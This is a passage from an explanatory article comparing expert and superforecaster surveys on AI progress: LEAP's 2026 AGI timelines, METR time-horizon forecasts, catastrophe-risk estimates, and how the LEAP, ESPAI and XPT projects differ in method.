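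Critics also objected to the scenarios. *A major flaw* argued that even the slowest one described something close to AGI, so people who expected little progress had no natural option, and this might have pulled their answers upwards. The institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds. Only a second version of the question could have shown whether the scenarios distorted the answers. The complaint that the slow scenario was absurdly ambitious is now weaker, at least for programming. In that scenario, AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take people less than eight hours, and METR's November 2026 results suggest that AI has reached that level.

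Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has made a related complaint about a later wave. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it objects that the institute's blog summary left out qualifications that appear in the full report on when AI would overtake superforecasters. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but readers of any survey would do well to check the exact question before quoting a result.

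### The 2026 timelines and revisions

The eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median date of 2047.

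The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). A straight line between their stated dates puts that at about 2057.

The gap between LEAP's date and the ESPAI's 2047 doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier than the date for HLMI, but it also requires a product on sale and a majority vote of the panel, which should make it later. The two surveys' respondents also come from different professions.

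LEAP is better suited to showing how opinions change because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and 2026, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The table shows the average rating among participants who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
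|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their ratings about twice as much as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. This is consistent with their having started out too sceptical, as the XPT's test scores suggest they did in 2022. Even so, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Nobody can break down the ESPAI's thirteen-year shift in the date for HLMI in this way.

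The same wave included a forecast that readers can already check. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

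That had already passed the public's forecast, and another 13% improvement would take it past the superforecasters'. The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have passed 3.5 hours before the end of May and eight hours around October. The panel's experts had given a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and its superforecasters had given the same chance of reaching it by 2028.

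METR's headline result in November, up to 27 hours, is for a 50% success rate on newer and harder tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts. Still, the end-2026 forecasts are almost certainly too low. All three groups gave nearly the same low answer, a small but clear example of a shared error that adding superforecasters to the experts did not remove.

### The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe

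In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates for two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI is only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

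| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one reached the scale being forecast.

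The dispute over the first wave matters because combining the two figures for 2100 requires knowing how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give a combined risk of 4%, and a 75% chance would give 8%. The institute's September 2026 announcement of its dashboard gives the experts' estimates without any scenario, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Weighting the rapid scenario at 25% and the slow one at 75% produces roughly the same figures. That 25% weight is close to the disputed 23%, but this may be a coincidence, since there was also a moderate scenario and medians don't necessarily combine this way.

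In the same wave, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Their low extinction forecasts in the XPT therefore don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

Questions about smaller harms also make the forecasts easier to test. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. This implies an overall chance by 2031 of about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because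 the models had already been released. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports an earlier wave of the survey, on whether AI will speed up AI research. As these questions resolve, they will test some of the assumptions behind an estimate of catastrophe.

### The three projects compared

The ESPAI's 5%, the XPT's 3% and LEAP's 10% describe different events, though writers sometimes compare them as rival estimates of one risk. The ESPAI's figure covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, the XPT's covers a fall in population to below 5,000, and LEAP's, which assumes rapid progress, covers the death of 10% of people. The only one of these outcomes that two of the projects share is a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, so the last row of the table compares only that outcome.

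| | ESPAI | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Private answers, but from one field and with links to past results | Private first answers, then months of discussion in teams | Same people surveyed repeatedly, with results published between waves |
| Information | Authors at leading AI venues | Experts on AI and other global risks, plus superforecasters | Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public |
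| Wording | Random assignment to different versions, which reveals large effects | Precise definitions, but a test on the public found enormous effects of answer format | Detailed scenarios, one set of which the institute first misreported |
| Incentives | $50 regardless of the answer | Rewards for accuracy, useful explanations and predicting other participants | Rewards for accuracy, including on questions that the panel's later votes will settle |
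| Scoring | Outsiders have scored some of the narrower tasks | 38 of 172 questions scored by 2025, with more due in 2030 | Built for scoring, but most questions are still open |
| AI-caused catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Not asked | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts several times higher | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
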